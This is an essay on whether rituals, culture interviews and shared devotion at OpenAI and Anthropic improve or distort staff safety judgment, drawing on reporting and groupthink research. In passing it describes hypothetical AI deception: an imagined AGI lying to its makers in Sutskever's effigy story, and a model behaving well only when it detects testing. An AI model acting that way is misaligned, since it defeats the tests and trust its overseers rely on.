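# Do ritual and shared devotion in AI labs sharpen or distort safety judgment?

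## Rituals and commitment practices in AI labs

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Two of the best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude and whose founders came mostly from OpenAI. Leaders of both have said that the technology could do enormous harm. Both companies have built commitment among their staff through interviews about values, regular addresses from leaders, their own vocabulary and occasional ceremonies. People who have worked in the labs or written about them disagree over how these practices affect safety. The practices may make staff quicker to notice a danger and firmer in acting on it, but they may also make staff more inclined to agree with one another and to excuse their own side.

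The best-known ceremony took place at an OpenAI offsite in 2022, where Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and then chief scientist, burned a wooden effigy in front of his colleagues. In the journalist Karen Hao's account of the ceremony in *Empire of AI* (2025), the effigy represented an artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. In the imagined scenario, OpenAI had built an AGI that it thought was aligned, meaning faithful to its makers' intentions, but then discovered that the AGI was lying and had a duty to destroy it.

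Alignment researchers worry about a model that behaves well in tests because it has learned what the testers want to see. Such a model would look like a success until the team discovered this. The team would then have to scrap the work it was proudest of, on evidence that some colleagues would surely dispute. Acting out that decision in a ritual beforehand might make it easier to take.

The scene is also a performance. Burning a piece of wood costs almost nothing compared with a finished model, which takes a great deal of money and years of people's careers to build. Such a gesture does not commit a company to any test, threshold or procedure.

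Hao had published a version of the story before, in "Inside the Chaos at OpenAI", a November 2023 Atlantic article she wrote with Charlie Warzel. The article drew on interviews with ten current and former employees, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Saga at OpenAI*. Business Insider relayed the passage at the time, citing two people familiar with the event. They placed it at a leadership offsite "earlier this year" and said that Sutskever had commissioned the figure from a local artist to represent "unaligned" AI. The dates in the two versions conflict, which could mean that one is wrong or that there were two fires. More importantly, only the book makes clear that the team had believed the AI was good, which makes the burning a warning about the team's own judgment rather than a denunciation of an AI everyone already knew to be bad.

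Hao was already working on the book when the article appeared, so the book and the article are not independent sources. *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker* (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2025) reports that she drew on about 90 current and former OpenAI employees, and that neither OpenAI nor Sutskever answered a request for comment. Hao later told Big Think that the company's only response to the book was a post in which its chief executive, Sam Altman, pointed readers to other books. In I'd Rather Be Writing's *Book review of 'Empire of AI'*, the technical writer Tom Johnson argues that Hao does not seem to take AGI seriously, which makes her picture of OpenAI's ideological struggles somewhat one-sided. This objection applies more to her interpretation than to her account of the event itself. The anonymous testimony from people close to the event is reasonably good evidence that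 it happened, but weaker evidence of what the people around the fire thought it meant.

### Terms and a four-step test

A ritual is a fixed, repeated, shared action whose form carries meaning beyond its practical effect. By this definition, a single burning is a ceremony and becomes a ritual only if the company repeats it. Commitment practice is a wider term for anything an organization does to bind members to it or to its purpose, such as a demanding entry test, a sacrifice, an oath or a regular gathering. Most of what reporters have described at AI labs fits the wider term, and much of it resembles ordinary practices at other companies.

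Shared devotion means members' strong common attachment to a mission, a leader, a standard or the organization itself. These attachments can conflict. An employee devoted to a safety standard may have to oppose the leader who announced it, and a colleague devoted to the organization may find good reasons to relax the standard. Outsiders often find it hard to tell which attachment a given practice strengthens.

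Safety judgment is the ability to notice a danger, say so, be heard, and change or stop the work when the evidence calls for it. That makes four steps, and a lab can fail at any of them. Take an engineer who is testing a new model shortly before release:

- Noticing: she sees that the model behaves differently when it can tell that it is under test, and she does not put the result down to a faulty script.
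- Speaking: she reports it beyond her own team, although the launch is a week away.
- Being heard: someone with authority over the launch reads the report and weighs it on its merits.
- Changing course: the company delays, alters or abandons the release.

An engineer's sharp observation protects nobody if the engineer never shares it, or if a report of it reaches the chief executive but doesn't change an unsafe launch.

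A single practice can affect the steps differently, so it helps to consider them separately. Sutskever's fire dramatized only the last step, the destruction of the system. The AGI's deceit was already established in the story, so nobody present had to detect the lie, raise it despite resistance or persuade a sceptical superior.

Evidence about what labs do falls into three grades, based on its source. A claim is on the record if a named person has stated it publicly or a public document shows it. Anonymous testimony comes from people a reporter has interviewed but does not name, sometimes with documents the reporter has seen. A rumour has no identifiable witness. A claim's grade does not settle whether it is true, because an executive speaking on the record about company culture has a strong incentive to flatter it, and an unnamed former employee may be right.

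### OpenAI

Hao and Warzel, citing anonymous testimony, reported in their Atlantic article that Sutskever led employees in chanting "Feel the AGI" at the company's 2022 holiday party, in the same period as the effigy. The phrase is about sensing how near or how large the coming technology is. Unlike the effigy, it has no safety content, and someone who expects AGI to go wonderfully could chant it as readily as someone who dreads it. A chant at a party also doesn't show how many of those present took it as a creed and how many as a joke.

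Sutskever's talk of a bunker is similarly doubtful evidence of ritual. In 2023 he told his team, "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI", and added that entering it would be optional, according to people present whom Hao interviewed and Hetzner and Ivanova quote. His stated reason was that governments would want the technology badly enough to endanger its makers. One researcher who was there told Hao that Sutskever belonged to a group who believe AGI will bring about "a rapture", and meant the word literally, but this is one unnamed colleague's reading of other people's beliefs. The bunker remark is also not a practice, though it gives some idea of the talk that surrounded the ceremonies.

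Hao says OpenAI has a "quasi-religious sense of purpose". In Democracy Now!'s *Journalist Karen Hao on Sam Altman, OpenAI & the “Quasi-Religious” Push*, she argued that no scientific evidence shows AGI can be built, so the conviction that it is coming soon rests on belief. Her label therefore depends on a judgment about the technology rather than on fires and chants, and a reader who thinks AGI is likely has less reason to accept it. She also pointed to a 2013 blog post in which Altman quoted a saying that the most successful people build religions, and reflected that the best way to do so is to build a company. The post predates OpenAI by two years and shows Altman's interest in the idea, but not what he later did with it.

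Shared language is the most widespread of these practices and the hardest to attribute to one company. In *Gods and Demons* (2025), a chapter of her book, Hao traces much of it to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good by calculation, and to the overlapping AI safety community. Members speak of their "timelines", or how soon they expect milestones such as AGI, and their "p(doom)", the probability they assign to AGI ending in catastrophe or extinction. "Takeoff" is the process by which an AGI improves itself into something far beyond human ability. As people from this community took jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic and elsewhere, the words spread through the industry. The terms let colleagues quantify and compare their fears quickly, and they also mark who belongs. Hao also argues that the camps hoping for AGI and those fearing it were "preaching from the same bible", since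 both treated its arrival as close to certain and wanted to control it themselves.

OpenAI has also had a team to promote its stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Altman announced the mission alignment team, led by Joshua Achiam, in September 2024. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company later broke the team up, moved its seven employees elsewhere and gave Achiam the title of chief futurist. The vivid evidence about OpenAI comes from 2022 and 2023 and centres on Sutskever, who left in 2024, so it is not a reliable description of the company today.

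### Anthropic

The evidence about Anthropic is more recent, and more of it is on the record. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said on a podcast in February 2026 that he spends a third of his time, perhaps 40%, on making sure the company's culture is good. *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei says he spends up to 40% of his time* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes his main method, a talk he gives to the company every two weeks. He speaks for about an hour from a three- or four-page document, on subjects from product strategy to geopolitics, and takes questions. A large fraction of the staff attends, in person or online. The talk is called "DVQ", short for Dario Vision Quest, a name Amodei says he resisted at first because it sounded psychedelic. Between talks, he writes answers and reflections in a Slack channel.

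Amodei's talks to staff come closer to the definition of a ritual than any other practice at either company, because they are fixed, repeated and shared. They are also staff meetings, which most large companies hold. The sources differ on how often the talks take place. Stephanie Palazzolo of The Information, a technology news service, called them monthly and heard "more than slight religious overtones" in them. In 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a Chinese translation of a later profile from The Information, they take place twice a month, and Amodei works through a sprawling document on AI, politics, war and human society. An unnamed investor says in the same profile that Amodei is more like a religious leader than a chief executive, but this is an outsider's opinion and adds no information about the talks.

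Amodei says his aim is to earn a reputation for telling the company the truth and acknowledging problems, and that he can be "unfiltered" because Anthropic tries to hire people it trusts. If he does speak this way, staff learn of problems that other companies would hide, which should help them notice when something is wrong. It is harder to predict whether it makes them more willing to speak up. Questions after an hour's address may correct him or only prompt him to say more, depending on what people dare to ask.

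The Washington Post examined the content of these messages in November 2026. Its report, excerpted in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026), drew on more than a dozen anonymous sources familiar with the company, several of them current or former employees. They described beliefs that are treated as obvious inside Anthropic, including that AI will inevitably surpass humans and that the United States must limit China's AI development. In a 2022 memo made public in a court filing, Amodei told staff that he saw a 20 to 30 percent chance that AGI would destroy humanity or permanently stunt it. The Post also reported that employees call themselves "Ants", but many companies have nicknames for their staff, so this is weak evidence of shared devotion.

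Anthropic's applicants must pass a culture interview before they ever hear a Vision Quest. Daniela Amodei, the company's president and Dario's sister, has said that it has had one "since day one", and the Post found the interview mentioned on an archived copy of the careers page. Former employees told the Post that it applied even to back-office and policy roles. Most of what is known about the interview's content comes from anonymous accounts that Axios' *Scoop* collected. A nominated employee conducts it, using questions that the company suggests but does not fully script. Candidates describe a moral quandary they have faced and how they handled it. One applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if Anthropic someday gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the decision sent the stock to zero. Others remembered a milder question about safety trade-offs that might hurt revenue.

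Two former employees told Axios that the stock question had not always been part of the interview, and posts on Blind, an anonymous site for workers, date it to 2025. A source also said that Amodei had wondered whether newer employees were joining for the right reasons. Anthropic most likely added the question when its shares became valuable enough to attract people who wanted them. The question became less hypothetical when the company went public in November 2026.

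Of the four steps, the interview question concerns changing course. A lab whose staff would accept losing their wealth can stop a dangerous project with less resistance from them. But an interview answer is weak evidence of that willingness, because it commits the candidate to nothing and some candidates pay thousands of dollars for coaching and mock interviews. One writer on Blind reported answering honestly that they would not be happy to see the stock go to zero, and sensing that the interviewer disliked the answer. Nobody can check that account, but if it is accurate, the question may reward people who know the expected reply as well as people who mean it. Anthropic does look beyond the candidate's own word. An engineer who went through the process told The Information that recruiters often question former colleagues and friends about a candidate's character, and that a recruiter had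 said only a small percentage of applicants come through the interview unscathed.

In the remark that has drawn the most attention, an Anthropic hiring manager texted a candidate, who did not get the job, that the culture interview was "a bit of an 'are you ready for the cult' interview". The testimony is anonymous, but the Post reviewed a screenshot, so there is little reason to doubt that someone sent the message. It reads as a joke, though critics take it as an admission. It shows that at least one person who hired for Anthropic knew how the interview looked, but a single text is not enough to establish how the interview affects the people who pass it.

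### The worship rumour and the other labs

In September 2026 a rumour circulated that some Anthropic engineers worship Claude. Tangermann (2026), in *Cult of Anthropic Insiders Rumored to Be Worshipping Claude as a God*, took it from a Spectator column by Sean Thomas, who introduced his comment on it with "If true". Tangermann names no engineer, quotes no witness and describes no act of worship, so the rumour deserves no weight as evidence about Anthropic. Tangermann also writes, crediting The Information, that job candidates pledge allegiance to AI safety. The applicants who spoke to Axios described questions and answers rather than an oath.

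The evidence for comparing labs is weak. Palazzolo judged Anthropic's workforce to be perhaps the most ideologically devoted of any model developer, while Hao told Big Think that OpenAI took the mission-driven habits of Silicon Valley "to a different level". Both are reporters' impressions, not measurements of devotion across companies. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in 2024 that rivals talk almost as if "they're creating God or something" and that Meta was not doing that, but his remark concerns attitudes and gives very little information about how Meta recruits or addresses its own staff. The attention to OpenAI and Anthropic may only reflect where reporters have looked, and it does not show that commitment practices are absent at Meta, Google DeepMind or xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

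## The case that shared devotion sharpens safety judgment

People who defend strong commitment practices argue that these practices help a lab at every step from noticing a danger to changing course. They make four claims. Screening applicants for attachment to the mission keeps out people who would trade safety for money. A shared purpose keeps staff alert to dangers that are rare or have not yet occurred. Trust makes bad news easier to deliver. And staff far from the top who reason from the same premises as their leaders can make good decisions without waiting for orders.

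Dario Amodei has made versions of the first and third claims about Anthropic. The second comes mostly from Raymond Arnold, who created a yearly ceremony for a community worried about AI risk, and the fourth mostly from Karl Weick, an organizational theorist. Neither Arnold nor Weick was writing about AI labs. The claims depend on one another. Amodei says he can speak frankly because Anthropic tries to hire people it trusts, so his frankness becomes riskier if that screening fails.

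### Screening for mission

*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei spends 40% of his time on culture* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported in June 2026 that Anthropic's latest valuation was $965 billion. At that valuation, an employee's shares may be worth more than everything else they own, and a delay to a model could lower their value. An engineer who reports a problem a week before launch is therefore asking her colleagues to accept a loss. Those who joined mainly for the money have a reason to find fault with her evidence. Defenders of the culture interview expect it to screen out such people.

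Amodei adds that screening affects how colleagues judge each other's motives. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he wants everyone at Anthropic to have faith that their colleagues are "working for the right reason" and not trying to get ahead at their expense. At some other AI companies, which he did not name, he sees "decoherence and people fighting each other". Amodei is a chief executive comparing his own company with its rivals, so his remarks are better evidence of what he wants than of whether he has achieved it.

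The claim is false if employees who passed a mission interview resist a costly delay as strongly as employees who never had one. A company could check this the next time a safety decision costs it real money, by looking at which employees supported the decision, lobbied against it or left afterwards.

Even successful screening would leave the company under commercial pressure. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that in early 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge from its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. It had pledged to stop training its AI beyond a certain level of capability unless it could guarantee that its safety measures were adequate. Anthropic attributed the change to competition and a lack of regulation. That explanation gives no reason to think its staff wanted money more than safety, but competition alone may lead a company's leaders to relax a commitment, even if every employee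 passed the interview.

### Attention to rare dangers

When tests come back clean and deadlines approach, lab staff can lose sight of a danger that nobody has ever seen. Defenders of shared devotion say that a common purpose helps staff keep it in mind. In *Whatever your job is, we are all about doing that thing*, an interview study of elite air force teams, members whose shared identity centred on reliability sought out uncertainties and treated anticipating problems as a core part of the job. If that carries over to AI, it matters a great deal what staff are devoted to, because engineers who are proud of finding faults will be more likely to look for them than engineers who are proud of shipping first.

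Arnold makes the most developed argument for using ritual to hold attention in this way. In 2011 he invited about 20 friends to his home in New York for food, songs, candles and stories about how the world came to be as it is. The evening grew into the Secular Solstice, which groups in several countries now hold each winter. He explained his reasons in *Winter Solstice*, a series of essays on LessWrong, a forum about human reasoning where much of the early discussion of AI risk took place.

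Arnold starts from the gap between what people know and what they feel. Someone can accept that a million people are starving and still be moved more by one orphan they meet. People who may live in the distant future move them even less. Arnold wrote that training in careful reasoning had made him better at identifying good solutions but had not made him care about them in proportion. He defines a ritual as a symbolic action that transforms the person who takes part, and he built the Solstice to bring participants' feelings into line with what they already believed on reflection. He reported that preparing it finally helped him give existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its future, the weight it deserves.

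The equivalent in an AI lab would be an engineer who accepts in principle that a model might deceive its testers but has never felt that possibility as a reason to stay late and rerun a test. A ceremony might make the engineer feel it.

The evidence for this is thin, as Arnold makes fairly clear. He is one organizer describing a change in himself that took several weeks of intense preparation, and he did not think the first Solstice had given other people the same experience.

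Arnold also concedes that ritual reinforces whatever ideas it carries, including wrong ones, and that even a true idea can take up far more of people's time than it deserves. He borrows the phrase "happy death spiral" for enthusiasm that feeds on itself. One song at the first Solstice celebrated the singularity, a hoped-for or feared moment when technology transforms the world beyond recognition. Arnold found it moving to sing with a group that took the idea seriously, and also "slightly terrifying". An anonymous participant told him it felt like worship, and he agreed that this was concerning.

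As safeguards, Arnold proposes that organizers build evaluation into the ritual, drop elements that no longer hold up, and even write parodies that refute old ideas. Participants should decide beforehand, with a clear head, whether they think the ceremony's ideas are true. He admits that none of this works if people take part without thinking. In the community's Litany of Tarski, for example, the speaker wishes to believe a claim if it is true and to disbelieve it if it is false. Arnold says the words are useless to anyone who is not seriously considering both possibilities.

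His main defence is that a few evenings of singing influence beliefs less than spending the rest of the year among people who discuss the same idea constantly. This seems right, and it applies with more force to a lab, where staff hear the same forecasts from colleagues every working day, so their everyday conversation is a greater concern than a chant at a holiday party. But this does not show that adding ritual to all that talk is harmless.

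A company would also find it hard to meet Arnold's condition that people enter a ritual willingly, since he says nobody can be coerced into the experience. A friend can decline a Solstice invitation without much consequence, but the person leading a ceremony at a company offsite may influence an employee's next promotion. Arnold later added that organizations more sensitive about their public image should probably avoid ritual altogether, so even he, an advocate of ritual, does not clearly recommend it to a company like Anthropic.

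A lab could test the claim about attention by having managers plant a few known errors in safety evaluations and count how many each team catches. If the more devoted teams catch no more than the others, or if their vigilance fades just as fast over a long quiet period, shared purpose is not improving attention in the way its defenders expect.

### Trust and the price of bad news

Amodei told Patel that he spends so much time on culture partly because, with 2,500 people at Anthropic, he can no longer be closely involved in training every model, launching it and building the products. He considers making Anthropic a place where people work together a more "leveraged" use of his time because it affects all of those activities at once. He also cannot explain the company's strategy and values to each person individually, so he writes or speaks to everyone. He prefers this to passing a message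 down a chain "six levels deep", where each manager may soften or distort it.

He says executives talk defensively in public, in what he calls "corpo speak", because some of the audience will interpret their words in bad faith. He sees no need for this inside a company of trusted people, and argues for speaking without filters there. Anthropic also surveys its employees, and he writes answers to the concerns they raise.

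In this account, information flows mostly from Amodei to the staff, but safety depends at least as much on staff reporting bad news to leaders. His openness could encourage such reports. A chief executive who admits problems in front of the whole company shows that admitting problems is normal there, and an engineer who has heard him do it many times may expect her own report to be received better. She also has less reason to fear that others will see the report as an attack on a rival team.

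*Propagation, not aggregation*, a theoretical paper on how individuals and organizational culture affect each other, describes a more general mechanism. When people act on shared values, they change their colleagues' conditions in ways that make it easier for them to do the same. Over time the pattern stabilizes, and the personal burden of acting on the values is "lowered, not removed". Dissent is still uncomfortable, and whoever gives up a short-term gain still loses it. This is a reasoned model rather than a measurement. In the model, the cycle starts only if colleagues respond well to the first few people who speak up.

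Frankness from leaders could also have the opposite effect. Quiroz-Gutierrez compares Amodei's style to the "radical transparency" of Ray Dalio, the founder of the investment firm Bridgewater Associates, who encourages employees to give honest feedback even to senior people. Some critics say such a blunt culture can make employees more closed off. Early warnings of danger are often half-formed, and someone who has watched a leader harshly criticize a weak argument in public may keep such a worry private.

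Anthropic's surveys suggest a way to test whether trust makes bad news easier to report. A company can compare the concerns that staff raise anonymously with those they raise under their own names, in front of their managers. If trust has this effect, the two lists should be similar. A large gap would count against the claim, especially if it were widest in the most devoted teams. It would also count against the claim if leaders repeatedly learned of serious problems from journalists or departing employees.

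### Shared premises and local decisions

The fourth claim comes from Weick's 1987 paper "Organizational Culture as a Source of High Reliability", which draws its examples from air traffic control and NASA. According to a 2019 summary by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, Weick argued that as technologies became more complex and prone to accidents, the people running them needed a richer understanding to match. He recommended better communication, appropriate delegation, praise for reliability and storytelling.

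Delegation raises a problem that the sociologist Charles Perrow described in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*. He wrote about systems that are both complex, so operators can't foresee how the parts will interact, and tightly coupled, so a failure in one part spreads quickly to others. As Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) explain in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, centralizing control makes an organization simpler but couples its parts more tightly, and decentralizing it has the opposite effects. Perrow concluded that large organizations will remain prone to accidents because they can't be both centralized and decentralized.

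Weick's answer was that an organization can centralize the premises of decisions while decentralizing the decisions themselves. Premises are the assumptions people bring to a decision, such as what counts as a warning sign and which mistakes are worse. Leaders set these premises and leave the decisions to whoever is closest to the problem. Suppose everyone at a lab has absorbed the premise that an unexplained test result is a fault until someone shows otherwise. An engineer who sees a training run behave strangely will pause it without calling the chief executive, and a colleague in another office would do the same. Unlike a written rule, a premise can guide people in situations that no one foresaw.

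Armed forces use a similar idea. *Striving for safety*, a paper on communication and decisions in complex organizations, describes "command intent", under which senior commanders set the general goals. Field officers, who can see the local situation, choose the actions themselves instead of passing their information up the chain and waiting for authorization.

Stories are useful because an organization that runs dangerous technology can't safely learn mainly by trial and error. According to AHRQ's summary, people learn through storytelling how the system works, what errors it might produce and how to handle them. Unlike the instruction "report anomalies", a good story about a near miss includes what the operator saw, why she almost dismissed it and what changed her mind.

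When people hear a story together at a ceremony, each of them learns its premise and knows that the others heard it too. That shared knowledge matters to an engineer deciding whether colleagues will back her if she stops a run on her own initiative. On this reading, Sutskever's burning of an effigy conveyed a useful premise, but doing it once at a leadership offsite would not have spread that premise far unless people kept telling the story to new staff.

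The case for delegation is stronger at an AI lab because decisions are made quickly. Amodei told Patel he worries that some critical decision will reach him as a half-page memo with two minutes to choose between A and B, and that he will pick B because he has to eat lunch. He was talking about how history gets made, and did not connect this to his work on culture. But Weick's scheme would leave some of those choices to people who had studied them for longer.

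However, the scheme needs real delegation. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies lessons from past technological disasters to AI, argues that culture affects which safety actions seem possible and legitimate but does not carry them out. Whether an action changes anything depends on authority, incentives and how the organization makes decisions. An engineer who shares every premise but is not allowed to pause a training run still has to wait for someone who is. Amodei's explanation of his culture work covers how he spreads premises but not who below him may stop a run or a launch. A lab that relied on the speeches alone would adopt the shared premises in Weick's argument but not the delegation.

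To test the claim, a lab could give several teams the same ambiguous incident and ask each to act without consulting the others. If their decisions clash, or if they all wait for instructions, the premises are failing to coordinate them. The lab would need to repeat the exercise over the years because of what Williams and Yampolskiy, following earlier accident research, call "practical drift". People gradually adapt written procedures to make their work easier, and the organization discovers how far practice has moved only when an emergency demands close coordination. The organizers should also know the right answer to each incident, since teams that share a mistaken premise will agree and all be wrong.

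### Whether selecting for mission selects for agreement

One objection is that a company that hires people for their attachment to its mission may end up with people who think alike. They would trust one another and coordinate smoothly, but they would also share blind spots.

Amodei replied to Patel that Anthropic is more likely to succeed because everyone is "on the same page about the mission" and is also "debating and discussing how best to accomplish the mission". His defenders could add that colleagues who agree on the goal and trust each other's motives can argue harder about everything else, because they are less likely to hear criticism as a bid for power. Two doctors who both want the patient to live, for example, can disagree bluntly about the surgery.

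This is a good reply as long as the company selects people only for sharing its goal. But a lab's mission usually comes with beliefs about how the world works. The Washington Post's sources described beliefs about AI and China at Anthropic that are a forecast and a strategy, and a company that wants good safety judgment needs people who will question both.

Arnold ran into the same difficulty with the Solstice. He devoted fewer songs and stories to specific empirical claims than to values, and was ready to discard any such claim, however pretty the lyric. But he also found that general praise for science or humanism did not satisfy people, and that specific ideas about the future gave the group its identity. A lab faces the same temptation to celebrate specific claims, because "make AI go well" would attract almost anyone, while "make AI go well by building it first" attracts the people who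 will work hardest at building it.

Hiring and promotion records would show whether Amodei's distinction holds in practice. If it does, Anthropic will have hired and promoted some people who share its purpose but doubt its strategy, including people who think it should not train frontier models. If such applicants rarely pass the culture interview, or pass it and then leave, the company is selecting for agreement about strategy as well as purpose.

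## The case that shared devotion distorts safety judgment

A company that hires people who agree with its strategy has fewer people to notice when the strategy is failing. Critics of commitment practices think the harm continues after hiring and describe four ways it can happen. Members of a close group hold back doubts because they want to agree. They trust their own good intentions so much that they take risks, or gather power, in ways they would condemn in a competitor. The most doubtful members leave, and those who stay hear fewer objections. Staff also come to plan around a leader's forecasts as if they were facts, without checking them.

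Any of these can occur without the others. A lab whose staff argue constantly may still share a flattering view of itself, and doubters may still leave a lab with an uninspiring chief executive. They also distort judgment at different stages. The wish to agree mainly stops people from speaking, whereas an unquestioned forecast can stop them from noticing that anything is wrong.

### Pressure to agree

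The standard account comes from the psychologist Irving Janis's *Victims of Groupthink* (1972). He used the term for what happens when a close group's wish to agree overrides its appraisal of the facts. His best-known case is the Bay of Pigs, the failed landing of about 1,400 Cuban exiles that President Kennedy approved in 1961. Arthur Schlesinger, an adviser, had put his objections to Kennedy in writing but said little in the meetings. The president's brother Robert took him aside and told him the president had made up his mind and he should not push further.

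Janis set out the model as a chain of causes:

- Conditions: The group is cohesive, meaning that its members value belonging to it. It may also be cut off from outside opinion, have a leader who promotes a favoured option, lack a method for weighing choices, or draw its members from similar backgrounds. Stress adds to the risk, especially after a recent failure or when nobody can see a better option than the leader's.
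- Symptoms: Members feel that the group cannot fail and do not question its morality. They explain away warnings and caricature opponents. They censor themselves, take silence for consent and lean on anyone who disagrees, and some make it their job to keep unwelcome information out.
- Results: The group considers few options, neglects the risks of the one it prefers, searches for information selectively and makes no plan for failure.

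Some of these conditions are easy to find at Anthropic. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that most of its early employees came from the AI safety community and many from effective altruism. The profile that 凤凰网 translated describes Amodei as seldom listening to opinions from outside his inner circle. Some investors complained to The Information that he ignored even industry veterans on serious threats to the company, such as its conflict with the Pentagon. However, Anthropic has a published safety framework, and Janis would count a set procedure as protection. His theory also describes small groups that make decisions face to face. At a lab, the relevant group is the few people who decide whether to release a model, and outsiders know almost nothing about how they argue.

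Resemblance to the groupthink model proves little, because Janis built the theory largely by looking for its symptoms in decisions he already knew had gone badly. Ramon Aldag and Sally Fuller made this objection in their 1993 critique, "Beyond Fiasco". In 1998, Roderick Kramer re-examined the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam decisions using records Janis did not have, and concluded that the presidents' political calculations explained more than groupthink did.

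Experiments have given the model limited support. In 1977 Matie Flowers put students into teams of friends or teams of strangers, and trained the leaders either to invite ideas or to push their own. Teams with open leaders proposed more solutions and used more of the available facts, but friendship among members made no detectable difference. Carrie Leana found in 1985 that strangers held back more information than people who had worked together, the opposite of what the model predicts. In 1992 Philip Tetlock and colleagues rated historical accounts of government decisions, including some of Janis's own cases. They found that faulty structure and procedure predicted a drive for agreement, but cohesion and stress did not.

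A 1994 meta-analysis by Brian Mullen and colleagues found no dependable overall effect of cohesion on decision quality. Cohesion tended to go with worse decisions when it was based on members liking one another or when Janis's other conditions were also present, and with better decisions when it was based on commitment to the task. Mullen and Carolyn Copper published a wider analysis the same year, covering group performance of all kinds. Cohesive groups performed slightly better, and commitment to the task explained this more than friendship or pride in the group did.

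Cohesion alone is a weak and inconsistent predictor of poor decisions. Most of the experiments gave students short tasks with no career or fortune at stake, so they may understate the effect of cohesion in a company, but they give critics no basis for assuming that a close-knit lab decides badly. The findings on leaders are more consistent, and more worrying for a company whose chief executive regularly speaks for an hour before taking questions. Kennedy seems to have drawn a similar lesson from the Bay of Pigs. In the Cuban missile crisis 18 months later, he consulted many of the same advisers but stayed away from some meetings, brought in outside experts and told people to challenge one another. Janis used that episode as his example of a cohesive group deciding well.

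### Virtue as a licence

Anthropic has been accused of one of Janis's symptoms, an unquestioned belief in the group's own morality. A former employee who left in 2026 told the Washington Post, in a passage that Slashdot excerpts, that the prevailing attitude was "because we're doing it responsibly, it's responsible to acquire more power". This is one person's paraphrase of colleagues' views, given anonymously for fear of retaliation, and a former employee may put those views unkindly. But it is not far from the company's public position. An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company wants a "race to the top on safety", which requires it to build AI carefully and also to succeed commercially.

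The reasoning has some merit. If someone will build very powerful AI whatever Anthropic does, it is better for careful people to lead. If Anthropic's people are careful, then whatever puts them further ahead makes the world safer. The weak point is the claim that they are careful, which becomes harder to question as more people rely on it. An engineer who reports that a safeguard has failed is also challenging her colleagues' stated reason for working there. The argument also supports gaining more power however dangerous the technology turns out to be, since greater danger makes it more urgent for the careful company to lead.

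D'Ancona (2026), in a hostile opinion column titled *Inside the cult of Anthropic*, alleges "the recklessness of those who believe absolutely in their own rectitude". Nate Soares, who co-wrote a book arguing that nobody should build superintelligent AI, makes a more careful version of the charge in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, posted under the username So8res (2026). He does not claim to know whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone because you expect to do it more safely than a competitor. But he argues that anyone who does so has an even greater duty to do everything in their power to change the circumstances that seem to force the choice, and that Anthropic's leaders are not doing this.

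Money makes the licence more tempting. D'Ancona writes that the average wealth of Anthropic's employees was $59 million at the price at which its shares began trading. Much of this is promised to good causes, with founders pledging 80 percent of their equity and employees 50 percent. Employees were already being asked to pledge in the company's early years. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Ivan Vendrov (2026), who held a junior role there from late 2022 to May 2023, recalls a recruiter asking whether he would like to pledge two-thirds of his equity and adding that all the co-founders had done so. He warns that he is writing from memory and giving the gist of conversations. Such a pledge should make a costly delay easier to accept, because the employee has less to lose personally. But it also gives the employee a reason to feel generous about working there and a new argument for keeping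 the share price up.

Psychologists have studied something similar called moral licensing, in which people who have just done or recalled a good deed then behave a little worse. Irene Blanken and colleagues combined 91 such studies in 2015 and found a modest average effect. The effect was larger in published studies than in unpublished ones, so the true effect is probably smaller than that average. The experiments involve minor choices, so it would be a stretch to use them to explain a company's strategy.

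Anthropic has also made decisions that a simple appetite for power does not explain. Even d'Ancona acknowledges that it put a $200 million Pentagon deal at risk by refusing to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and that in April 2026 it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from public release because of what the model might do to computer security. People who believe strongly in their own virtue may turn down money because of that belief. It is harder to act responsibly when doing so would mean falling behind. Before the company's shares began trading in November, Amodei said that it would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe and will stay under human control. A long delay while a competitor pulled ahead would be good evidence that he meant it.

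### When doubters leave

A group can become more extreme even if none of its members does. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk whose essays shaped much of LessWrong's culture, explained how in *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* (2007). He took the idea from a technique in which physicists cool a cloud of atoms by holding it in a trap that only the fastest atoms can escape. Those atoms carry away more than their share of the energy, so the rest become colder on average. Yudkowsky suggested that when a group suffers a shock, such as a failed prophecy or a scandal about its founder, the first to leave are the relatively sceptical members who had been restraining everyone else.

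Suppose ten researchers each estimate the chance that their company's plan is safe. Two say 30 percent, three say 60 and five say 90, which gives an average of 69. If the two most doubtful resign, the average rises to about 79, although nobody has changed their mind. The three at 60 percent are now the most doubtful. They hear arguments mostly from more confident colleagues, and may move towards 90 or leave too.

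Yudkowsky's evidence is anecdotal. He cites the followers of the novelist Ayn Rand, who split after a scandal and left her with the people who believed in her most, and a mailing list that moved left after its left-wing members drove out the libertarians with insults. He also uses *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 study of a group that expected flying saucers to rescue it from a flood. In 2025 Thomas Kelly argued from newly opened archives that the book misrepresented the group, and that the leader recanted and the group dissolved after the saucers failed to come. If Kelly is right, the group in the most famous example did not become more committed after its prophecy failed. The arithmetic still holds, but it is less clear how often real groups behave this way.

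Anthropic's founding may be the best example in AI. Several former employees told Nolan that its founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough. Anyone who shared this worry but stayed lost some senior allies. These departures would have made the remaining group less concerned about danger, but departures can also have the opposite effect, depending on what the people who left doubted. Anthropic has since lost employees too, including Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned over safety in September 2026.

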